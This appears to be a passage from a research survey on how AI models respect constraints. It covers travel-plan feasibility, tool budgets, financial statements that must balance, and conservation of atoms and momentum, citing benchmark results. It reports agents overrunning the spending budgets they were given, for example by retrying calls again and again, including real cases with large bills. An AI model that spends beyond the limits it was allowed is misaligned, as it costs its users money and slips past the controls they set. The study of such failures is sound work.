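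Many of these plans had errors, however. GPT-5.6 got everything right on 46.2% of the 533 requests that had a solution, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 4.9%. GPT-5.6 failed most often on needs that the request only implied, such as a hotel that suits a traveller with pets. DeepSeek-V3.2 usually scheduled two events without enough time to get from one to the other.

Another 267 requests were impossible, a third of them because the budget was too small for even the cheapest trip. The others were for a place or a direct flight that did not exist. An agent got credit only if it refused and gave the right reason, and GPT-5.6 did both 97.0% of the time.

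### What happens as constraints accumulate

Visits, transfers and queues use up the hours in a day as purchases use up money, so a long morning at a museum can make an evening booking impossible. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning under time limits with 150 trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Its hard constraints all concern time, and cover entry slots, opening hours, minimum visits and travel between places. Consecutive visits follow the order rule from project schedules, with a journey time τ and an arrival margin δ added: sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ, where s is the time the second visit starts and f is the time the first ends. The benchmark sets no spending limit. Plans must state the correct prices, but a wrong price does not make a plan infeasible.

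The test covered ten models, with the commercial ones at their default settings. The models looked up facts through tools that returned text. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 32.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 for 21.3%, Gemini 3 Pro for 14.7% and Qwen3-235B, the weakest, for 2.7%. Human volunteers reached 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks. When the tools returned pictures of web pages instead of text, GPT-5.2's success rate fell to 19.3%.

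Performance dropped sharply as the constraints mounted up:

| Hard constraints in the task | Average feasibility rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3 |
| 8–9 | 18.3 |
| 10–11 | 3.4 |
| 12 or more | 3.1 |

Some decline is inevitable because each added constraint is another chance to fail, but the drop to 3.4% feasible plans at 10 or 11 constraints is steeper than this alone would explain. If the models had kept each constraint independently and equally often, the first row would imply a success rate of about 86% per constraint, and about 20% of plans would still be feasible at 10 or 11. Wang and colleagues interpret the steeper drop as a limit on how much the models can plan at once, at around ten constraints. The limit varies by model, since 13.5% of GPT-5.2's plans were still feasible at 10 or 11.

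It is less clear which feature of the longer tasks lowers scores. The number of fixed appointments does not seem to explain it. The five models that ran separately averaged 18.0% on the 30 tasks with five appointments, the most in the benchmark, and 17.3% on all 150 tasks. Each appointment restricts everything around it, but it may also help by settling one of the choices in advance.

Finding the facts was not the main obstacle either. On those 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues also gave the models every slot, opening time and journey time in a structured list at the start. GPT-5.2's score stayed at 36.7%, two other models gained one task each, one did not change and one lost three. Removing the price sums and hotel choice from all 150 tasks barely helped GPT-5.2, which rose from 32.7% to 33.3%, but Doubao-1.8-Pro rose from 8.7% to 18.0%.

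Results for spending limits are less regular. In the TravelEval test, Claude Code kept to the budget on 65.1% of easy requests, 81.0% of medium ones and 28.0% of hard ones. The hard requests carry three or four preferences, including things to avoid, and 30% of them have a deliberately tight budget. Even if every request with a tight budget failed, those would make up less than half of the 72% that failed. The preferences probably cause some of the failures, since each one can rule out the cheapest options and so raise m.

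### Agents that pay as they go

An agent that pays for searches, data or computing time during a task cannot undo a bad purchase, and the amounts can be large. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets in real use. In a typical case, an agent keeps retrying something that costs a few cents, and nobody notices until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Because Khan looked specifically for overruns, the collection doesn't show how common they are.

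Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, measured how often agents overspend under controlled conditions. They took 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services to answer requests. For each task, they gave the agent 20 tools, each with a random price between 5 and 50 units per call, and a budget of 50, enough for about two calls at the average price. The prompt stated the prices and kept the agent informed of its spending, but nothing stopped the agent from going over budget.

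GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason before answering, broke the budget in 32.8% of tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, broke it in 12.4%. Without budget information, the two models overspent in 65.5% and 75.3% of tasks. Liu, Tian and colleagues trace the remaining overruns to repeated retries and fruitless exploration. They also found that GPT-5 nano overspent less often because it was more cautious, and that it solved only 59.1% of the tasks that were solvable within the budget.

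An agent can stay under a limit without using it well. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities by giving agents priced tools and a stated budget. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro overspent 74% and 99% of the time, respectively. The test is harsh because the cheap route uses 82 of the 90 units budgeted, so reading one extra document (22 units) puts the agent over budget.

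Another 115 questions needed a research tool, and the route that used it took about 322 units. GPT-5.4 sensibly never used the tool when the budget was 202 units, which was too small. Budgets of 370 and 644 units were large enough, but it used the tool on only 0.9% and 2.6% of the questions, and in most runs it called no tools at all. On questions that required fewer units, larger budgets led Gemini 2.5 Pro to do research it did not need, in 19.4% of runs at the largest budget.

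### Can an agent tell what a task will cost?

An agent that applies the test S + m ≤ B needs some idea of m. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models have one. First, the agent carries out a task with no limit, and the researchers record every turn and its cost. Then, for each turn except the last, they show the same model the record up to that point and the amount spent so far, and ask how much more the task will take. The model answers with a range or declares that the task can't be finished within the limit. The researchers use this replay because estimating during the original run would have used tokens and distorted the costs.

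For runs that ended in success, a range from L to H earns a score that depends on R, the amount the agent really went on to spend:

score = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent goes on to spend 1,000 tokens, a predicted range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful, and a range of 1,100 to 1,200 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. Declaring a task impossible also scores 0 if the agent goes on to complete it.

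The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments: Sokoban, questions that need several searches (Search-R1), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and a simulated warehouse. Sokoban and Search-R1 had token limits, and SWE-bench had turn limits. The warehouse had limits on cash, weeks and storage space at once, and holding more stock can raise revenue but uses up space.

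The models' ranges often missed the true figure. In the warehouse, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 50.2% of its ranges containing the true figure. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant did best with 44.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 30.3%. In the warehouse, the models usually predicted storage better than simple extrapolation, which multiplies the average spend per turn so far by the number of turns to come, but for cash the extrapolation was often just as good.

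For every model in every environment, more ranges fell below the true cost than above it throughout the runs. The weaker models were more optimistic. Lin and colleagues take that as a sign of overconfidence, since a model that merely found the tasks hard should have expected them to cost more.

In runs that went on to fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping each run the first time the model said "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Both results are possible because the models judged feasibility on every turn, so a model that usually said "feasible" could still say "impossible" once early in the run. Most of the savings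 came from the warehouse and software repair tasks, where runs are long.

Success at a task was weak evidence that a model could estimate the resources it would use. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated its resource use correctly more often (36.5% against 23.1%). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They are inconsistent about what this figure measures, applying it to how often estimates were correct in one place and to the feasibility judgements in another.

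Their published results list success rates for 15 combinations of model and environment, as the warehouse has no pass or fail. Across these, success and hit rate correlate at about 0.44. Qwen3-235B accounts for all of that, because it was poor at both. Among the other four models the correlation is roughly zero. (They also trained a small model to make better estimates. It learned to judge feasibility much more readily than to give accurate ranges.)

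### Budget trackers, hard stops and looking ahead

One simple remedy is to keep reminding the agent of its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Budget Tracker, which adds a note after every tool result giving the number of calls used and the number left for each tool. The budgets limit searches and page visits rather than money, and a run ends when either runs out, so the agent cannot exceed its budget. The problem was that agents used too little of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, but on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, it stopped after an average of 14.2 searches and 1.4 page visits, having either settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck.

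The tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these questions from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also made small gains. With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.8% right at a cost of 6.8 cents a question. Without the tracker, it needed 100 calls and 9.9 cents a question to reach about the same accuracy.

BATS, a fuller system by the same group, uses the remaining budget to decide what to do next. It keeps its plan as a branching checklist. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each clue in the question, then accepts it, investigates further, or switches to another line of inquiry. It reached 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it stopped at the first answer it accepted, instead of spending the rest of the budget on fresh attempts, it scored 18.7%, so those attempts accounted for about half of its gain over the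 plain agent.

When the budget is in money and nothing cuts the agent off, reminders help but don't guarantee that it stays within budget, as the overruns of GPT-4.1 mini showed. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that agents often exceed a budget stated in the prompt unless their training penalised overspending. A program outside the model can prevent overspending by refusing any call that the remaining money does not cover, but this can leave the agent with an unfinished task and nothing left to spend.

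INTENT, the planning method of Liu, Tian and colleagues, tries to prevent this by estimating m before every purchase. When the agent proposes a call, a second model, trained on records of earlier tool use, simulates the rest of the task, assuming every call works, to list the calls the agent is implicitly planning. It also estimates the probability ρ that each call will return the result the agent needs. A call that works with probability ρ takes 1/ρ attempts on average, so INTENT counts its cost as price/ρ.

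Suppose 35 units of the budget are left and the simulated plan has two calls, one at 10 units with a 50% chance of working and one at 15 units with a 75% chance. The list prices add up to 25, which is within the budget, but the expected cost with retries is 10/0.5 + 15/0.75 = 40. INTENT therefore blocks the first call and shows the agent the forecast so it can look for a cheaper plan. A multiplier on the total sets how cautious the method is. At 0.8, the estimate would fall to 32 and the call would go ahead. INTENT also blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget, whatever the forecast. That rule alone enforces the strict limit, while the forecast is meant to make the money last until the task is done.

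| Method, on 765 tasks | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget (%) | GPT-4.1 mini: solved (%) | GPT-5 nano: within budget (%) | GPT-5 nano: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices in the prompt | 34.5 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2 | 30.9 | 87.6 | 48.5 |
| Search that abandons over-budget paths | 100 | 44.9 | 100 | 57.2 |
| BATS with a hard stop | 100 | 53.0 | 100 | 52.8 |
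| INTENT | 100 | 63.8 | 100 | 76.0 |

Enforcing the limit increased both the number of tasks solved and the number within budget. With GPT-5 nano, INTENT solved 92.6% of the tasks that could be solved within the budget. Its results also held up better than the prompted agent's when the researchers raised or cut the prices of important tools by up to half. BATS did worse than the simple search with GPT-5 nano, though Liu, Tian and colleagues tested it on a different kind of task from the one it was built for.

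Planning increased token use. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the plain agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano, while BATS used 4.1 and 5.8 times as many. The budget in these tests covered only the tools, so the extra tokens did not count against it.

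## Do the accounts that models draw up balance?

A budget sets only an upper limit, but a company's accounts have to agree exactly. They rest on an identity, an equation that holds for every company at every moment:

assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) defines assets as things of value that a company owns, and liabilities as money it owes to others. Equity is what the owners would have left if the company sold all its assets and paid off all its liabilities. A balance sheet lists all three as of a given date.

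### Three entries and a balance sheet

Companies keep the identity true through double-entry bookkeeping. Each transaction becomes a journal entry with a debit side and a credit side, and the two sides have equal totals. Debits raise assets and expenses, while credits raise liabilities, equity and revenue. An entry on the opposite side lowers them. OpenStax's *3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, part of a free textbook, follows a small printing company through its first month. Here are three of its twelve transactions:

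| Transaction | Debit | Credit | Amount ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners buy shares for cash | Cash | Common stock | 20,000 |
| Company buys equipment, to pay later | Equipment | Accounts payable | 3,500 |
| Company pays a utility bill | Utility expense | Cash | 300 |

The bookkeeper then posts each amount to the ledger, which keeps a running balance for every account. Cash ends at 20,000 − 300 = $19,700. The utility bill is an expense, and expenses reduce equity, so equity is also $19,700. If these were the company's only transactions, its balance sheet would be:

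| Assets | $ | Liabilities and equity | $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 19,700 | Accounts payable | 3,500 |
| Equipment | 3,500 | Shareholders' equity | 19,700 |
| Total | 23,200 | Total | 23,200 |

A balance sheet balances because each entry has equal debits and credits. In any entry, debits minus credits to asset accounts give the change in assets, and credits minus debits to all other accounts give the change in liabilities plus equity. These two changes are equal because the entry's total debits equal its total credits. A program that adds up balanced entries therefore can't produce an unbalanced sheet, but a language model that writes the totals itself can.

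Balanced books can still be wrong, according to OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance*. If the bookkeeper had debited the $300 utility bill to equipment, both sides of the trial balance would still come to $23,500, but the company would appear to own $300 of equipment it doesn't have.

### From a pile of documents to a balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw up a full set of accounts from the paperwork. Each of its 710 records is a bundle of documents for one month, quarter or year of an invented business, containing invoices, bank statements, contracts, tax certificates and some plausible but irrelevant papers. The model also gets the opening balances and a list of allowed account names. It has to return the journal entries, the documents that support each one, and the closing balance sheet. In 230 of the records the documents contradict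 each other, and the correct answer is to identify which of 23 kinds of contradiction is present and draw up no accounts.

In one of the consistent records, a manufacturer receives an invoice for £37,480.16. That is $49,601.24 at the exchange rate on the day of the bill, but the same pounds cost $51,422.78 by the time the company pays. The correct books record the purchase at $49,601.24 and the difference of $1,821.54 as a currency loss. This takes three of the 23 entries the record needs.

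People wrote the business scenarios and accounting policies, and a program combined them and computed the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed 143 records covering every type and rejected none. The model receives the documents as clean text, so real paperwork would be harder.

Six models answered directly. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort, and the other five ran with reasoning off. Tumpati and colleagues scored each balance sheet in two ways. The reported sheet is the one the model wrote, and it counts as right only if every section matches the correct answer to the cent. To get the replayed sheet, a program ignores what the model reported, posts the model's own entries to the opening balances and works out the closing balance sheet that follows from them. These are the results for the 480 consistent records:

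| Model | Reported sheet right (%) | Replayed sheet right (%) | Entries written, as % of number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 91 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 | 54.8 | 94 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7 | 47.3 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 29.2 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 30.2 | 94 |

### Correct entries, wrong totals

DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the right balance sheet for 227 of the 480 records, but it reported the right sheet for only 32. For at least 195 records, it did the difficult part of the accounting and got the adding up wrong. A single entry usually depends on two or three documents, but the cash balance depends on every entry that touches cash, and one mistake there makes the whole sheet wrong. The number of documents matters too. Gemini 3 Flash reported the right sheet for 95% of the easiest records, which have about 8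 to 12 documents, and for 2% of the hardest, which have about 25 to 35 and involve more difficult accounting.

GPT-5 came first because its totals agreed with its entries. The entries themselves were no better than its rivals', and its replayed score was about the same as DeepSeek Chat's and well below Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5 was also the only model that could reason before answering, so it could keep running balances, while the others had to write each total straight into a fixed data format. That is probably the main reason for the difference, and it fits the scheduling results, but GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways. Running one model with reasoning on and off would be a better test.

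Grok-4.3 also has a small gap, but it wrote only 40% of the expected entries, and Tumpati and colleagues think this partly explains why its totals agreed with the entries it did write. The missing entries can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 left out nearly half of its entries and still had a gap of 26 points.

The replayed score is generous in that it ignores which documents the model cited. On the 143-record set, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents, so an auditor could not have traced them. Stronger instructions about citing lowered this share by only 1.4 points. Removing all the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests the model had trouble choosing between similar documents.

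### Showing a model its own discrepancy

If the entries are often right and only the totals are wrong, a model should be able to repair its balance sheet once it sees where the two disagree. Tumpati and colleagues tested this on the 143-record set. A program replayed the model's entries, compared the result with the reported sheet section by section, and sent back the differences. A message might give current assets as $48,500 in the submitted sheet and $51,300 in the replayed one, a difference of −$2,800. It never included a correct figure from the answer key. The model then had one chance to revise. (Bookkeepers use differences in a similar way. OpenStax notes that a gap divisible by nine may come from swapped digits, as when 3,500 becomes 5,300.)

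The share of correct reported sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. The researchers picked out 45 records where Gemini 3 Flash's entries were right but its reported sheet was wrong. One round of feedback fixed 84.4% of these, while having the model answer three times and using a program to choose the most consistent answer fixed only 28.9%. Prompts that told the model to check its own work changed its score by at most 2.5 points.

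This kind of feedback can't correct a wrong entry, because it only checks the model's answer against itself. It is also a roundabout way to get a balance sheet, since the program has already computed one by replaying the entries and could print it. The feedback is mainly useful as evidence that these models can often produce the right totals when told which ones are wrong.

Feedback also made the models worse at noticing contradictory documents. Without feedback, the six models noticed that something was wrong in 80% of their attempts at the 230 contradictory records and named the right contradiction in 72%. They scored 98% on bank statements whose closing balance did not fit the listed payments, but 60% on invoices whose subtotal, tax and total did not add up. After feedback on the 143-record set, which has 23 contradictory records, Gemini 3 Flash named the right contradiction in 3 fewer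 of the 23, Qwen 3 235B in 4 fewer and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12 fewer, a fall of 52 percentage points for Haiku. Gemini's loss could be chance, though it grew to 5 records after a second round of feedback.

This side effect is predictable, because a model that misses the contradiction and draws up accounts anyway gets back a list of differences to remove, with no indication that the documents might be wrong.

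### Finding errors in real statements

Models also have trouble checking finished accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) used the annual statements of 43 large US companies. Each set has a balance sheet, an income statement (revenue and costs over the year) and a cash flow statement. Some figures must match across statements, such as net income, which appears in both the income statement and the cash flow statement. Panda planted errors by changing a single number by 0.5% to 20%, then asked models whether the statements were consistent. The main comparison had 62 sets with an error and 43 without. The models had no tools, and the prompt listed relationships to check.

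| Model or program | Errors found, of 62 | Clean sets flagged, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 32 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5; MiniMax M2.5; DeepSeek V3.2 | 62 each | 43 each |

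Seven models flagged everything, so their perfect detection scores are worthless.

Most of the false alarms came from real but harmless differences, not arithmetic mistakes. Panda read GPT-4.1's 41 explanations and found 39 of this kind. The differences arose because the statements were simplified and left out some lines. In Cisco's, cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets are $35.0 billion, because lines such as prepaid expenses are missing. When a list is incomplete, the only safe check is that the visible parts do not exceed the total, but GPT-4.1 checked that they equalled it. It assumed structure that the system lacked, like the models in the first section that kept applying a constraint after its removal.

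The prompt was partly responsible, because its checklist included simple subtotals that hold only when every line is present. The rule-based program had the same problem. When Panda extended it from 15 rules to 30, including such subtotals, it found every error but also flagged every clean set. These models might do much better on complete statements or with clearer instructions. Panda also wrote a prompt that warns about omitted lines, but the comparison did not use it.

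Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also misleading. Some planted errors changed a figure like $532 million to $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model often pointed to the odd decimals. After Panda rounded the planted figures, the model found 49 of the 62 errors, still with no false alarms. That is still a good result, and it is strange that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything. Panda leaves the reason open.

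### Newer models with tools

Models that can run code make few numerical mistakes in single entries. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a command line and the highest reasoning setting available. The models had to reproduce the journal entries that seven organisations had recorded for 118 crypto-asset transactions. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts matched the recorded ones 97.8% of the time, but the most important account matched only 56.3% of the time. A typical task offered 569 accounts to choose from. Some of the mismatches may be defensible, since the benchmark measures agreement with what the organisation did.

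An entry can balance and still be wrong, as Khattab and colleagues showed when they checked their own scoring. They replaced every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced, and they scored 85% or 90% on nearly all tasks. Only a separate test for serious errors rejected them.

Models still struggle with longer jobs, even with good tools. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at invented companies, giving them code, spreadsheets and accounting software. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected tasks on which earlier leading models had done badly.

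Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 poor runs by the three best models. None failed because of a tool, and most failed in reasoning. In seven runs, the model worked out a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it, which resembles the lost totals in FinBalance.

In a sample task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. The model compared the firm's list of these costs with the matching account in its books, found zero in both, and concluded that the books needed no dollar correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses when they belonged in that account.

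## Do models conserve matter, energy and momentum?

Chemists keep accounts too, in atoms. When methane, the main component of natural gas, burns completely, it combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O

A chemical reaction rearranges atoms without creating or destroying any, so each element must have the same count on both sides.

| Element | Atoms before | Atoms after |
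|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Hydrogen | 4 | 4 |
| Oxygen | 4 | 2 in CO₂ + 2 in the water = 4 |

If a model predicts that burning a methane molecule produces one water molecule instead of two, two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom are missing. Anyone who can read the formulas can spot this without knowing how methane burns. Like a trial balance, though, the check misses some errors. The equation CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂ + O₂ has the same number of each kind of atom on both sides, but it gives the wrong products for complete burning.

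### How atoms vanish from text

Computer programs often store molecules as strings of characters in SMILES notation, which usually leaves out hydrogen atoms. Methane is C, carbon dioxide is O=C=O and water is O. Dots separate molecules, so the products of burning methane are O=C=O.O.O. A model that predicts reactions as text writes this string piece by piece. If it stops before the last water molecule, the products are missing two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that were in the reactants. The shorter string is still valid SMILES, and the format does not require the products to contain the same atoms as the reactants.

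Incomplete training data is one possible cause, since many of these models learn to predict only a reaction's main product. But complete data doesn't solve the problem. Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, trained a text-based predictor called Graph2SMILES on more than a million balanced reaction steps. Only 31.4% of its predictions conserved heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen), and only 14.3% also conserved protons and electrons. Writing out every hydrogen atom in the molecules' text strings raised the second figure to 17.3%.

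### Moving electrons instead of writing molecules

The FlowER model starts from a fixed list of atoms and predicts only where the electrons go. This works because a chemical bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms, so a reaction amounts to a rearrangement of electrons.

FlowER keeps track of the electrons in a bond-electron matrix, a format that the chemist Ivar Ugi championed in the 1970s. The matrix has one row and one column for each atom. An entry on the diagonal counts the outer electrons that an atom does not share, and any other entry gives the number of bonds between two atoms. Each bond appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal, so the sum of all entries equals the number of outer electrons. Here is the matrix for a hydroxide ion (OH⁻) that picks up a proton (H⁺) and becomes water:

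| | O | First H | Second H |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 6 → 4 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| First H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second H | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the oxygen's unshared electrons form the new bond. The changes of −2, +1 and +1 sum to zero, so the total stays at 8.

FlowER learns these changes by flow matching, a way of training a network to turn one state into another through many small moves. For each training step, the program blends the matrix before the reaction, x₀, with the matrix after it, x₁:

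xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1

It then adds random noise and trains the network to predict x₁ − x₀, the whole change. To predict a new reaction, FlowER starts from the reactants' matrix with noise added and applies the predicted change a little at a time until t reaches 1. The result becomes the starting point for the next reaction step, and the process stops when the model predicts no further change. Different noise can lead to different products, so repeated runs also give possible side products.

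FlowER conserves atoms because the rows of its matrix never change. To conserve electrons, it forces every predicted change to sum to zero, and the noise also sums to zero. The final matrix contains fractions, and ordinary rounding could change the total, so FlowER uses a rounding method that preserves the sum.

This guarantee did not make FlowER's first guess more accurate than Graph2SMILES's on familiar types of reaction. FlowER's first guess gave the right sequence of steps 88.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for Graph2SMILES. FlowER was ahead only when each model could make two or more guesses. Graph2SMILES's poor conservation rates presumably include its lower-ranked guesses, since its first guesses were usually correct and a correct answer to a balanced step is itself balanced.

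The advantage was much larger when data was scarce. After training on only 500 reaction steps, FlowER predicted about 35% of steps correctly on its first guess, while Graph2SMILES predicted almost none. FlowER also reached more than 80% accuracy on 11 of 12 unfamiliar reaction types after training on 32 examples of each. Balanced steps also let chemists compare the calculated energies of different stages, a comparison that makes no sense if atoms go missing between them.

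A prediction can conserve atoms and electrons and still be chemically impossible. About 5% of FlowER's predictions were invalid, some of them containing oxygen atoms with four bonds, because the model learns the rules about how many bonds an atom can form but doesn't enforce them. It also ignores temperature and concentration. On 22,000 reactions from 2024 patents that fitted no standard class, a narrow search found the recorded product for only 351. The approach also requires someone to know in advance which quantity to conserve and to build it into the model's format, which is far easier for a chemistry program than for a general language model.

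### Conservation in written problems

General models know the conservation laws well enough to solve most written physics problems. Experts re-examined six leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found that flawed problems and bad grading accounted for most of the gap between the best models' scores and a near-perfect score. Correcting these raised the score on CMT-Benchmark from 61.0% to 87.2%. Many physics problems require a conservation law, but a total score doesn't show how often the wrong answers broke one. The grading instructions in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) include a check that mass, energy and momentum are conserved, with a heavy penalty for physically impossible results.

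Using a conservation law well also means knowing when it doesn't apply. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests this with requests that contain contradictions. In one conversation, the user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation across a hydraulic jump, where fast, shallow water suddenly becomes slow and deep. The equation assumes that flowing water loses no mechanical energy, but in a jump much of that energy turns into heat, although total energy is still conserved. The assistant noticed the conflict, and the user agreed to use the momentum equation instead. In another conversation, the request combined a steady heat problem with an equation for changing temperatures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved the contradiction without mentioning it.

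### The same water in a different glass

Applying a conservation law to pictures is harder for models. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, gave a similar test to 112 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each question came with 3 to 16 frames from a video of someone spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw, pouring a liquid or reshaping playdough. The model had to answer whether the amounts were the same and, if not, which was larger.

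For each of the 192 videos, the researchers filmed a matching one in which the quantity did change, for example because some of the liquid stayed in the first glass. A model that always answers "the same" would get every question right in the first set and every one wrong in the second.

| Model | Right when unchanged (%) | Right when changed (%) | Right on both of a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
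| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 52.1 | 31.2 |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| People (six, on a sample) | 98.6 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

The smallest model in the table beat GPT-5 on the unchanged videos, and the second column shows why that means little. Guessing would get a third of the questions right, but only a ninth of the pairs. (Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a third, which makes the best models look closer to guessing than they are.)

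Much of the models' apparent knowledge of conservation came from the wording of the questions. When the frames were replaced with blank white images, 62 models answered "the same" roughly 70 to 85% of the time. On real videos where the amount was unchanged, they were right only about 60% of the time, so seeing the event made them less accurate.

Describing the videos in words didn't fix the problem, so poor visual perception is not the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues gave 12 models written captions instead of frames. The models still tended to answer "the same" for coins and straws, but they now nearly always answered that pouring a liquid or reshaping playdough had changed the amount. When the amount had stayed the same, they were right in only 1.4% of liquid cases and 4.4% of playdough cases. Another model had written the captions, and a detailed description of a rising water level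 may have misled the models being tested.

### Collisions that break the law

Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total momentum of colliding objects stays the same if no outside force acts. When a moving ball hits an equally heavy ball at rest, head-on and without losing energy, the first ball stops and the second moves off at the first one's speed. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, made computer-generated videos of collisions that follow this law and others that don't. In one altered world, the first object keeps its speed after the impact, and in another, only red objects do.

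The models saw example videos from the same world, each with a question and its answer. They then got the first frame of a new scene and chose one of four outcomes for a collision described in words. A model that learns from the examples should do as well in the altered worlds as in the real one. This is the accuracy of five commercial models with two examples per question:

| Model | Real law (%) | All objects break it (%) | Only red objects break it (%) |
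|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 92.3 | 70.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 52.1 | 48.5 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36.4 | 37.5 | 43.7 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it presumably kept choosing the real-world answer, a sensible default, even though the examples plainly contradicted it. Gemini 2 Flash adapted well when every object behaved oddly, and it got 98.2% right in a third altered world, where objects change their vertical speed after hitting an upright wall, but it did badly when the law depended on colour. All five are small, fast models that newer ones have since replaced.

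Success in an altered world was also weaker evidence of learning than it seemed. In tests of 13 open models, Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated videos but kept the written questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of comparisons, so the models were mostly copying a pattern from the text.

The same 13 models had trouble with ordinary collisions. Without examples, they scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 combinations of model and scenario. Their explanations often stated the right law, such as that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy, and then misapplied it. *NICE FACT* (2026) tested an earlier step, choosing which physical laws apply to a video of moving objects. All the vision-language models it tested scored below 40% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong choices and missed ones.

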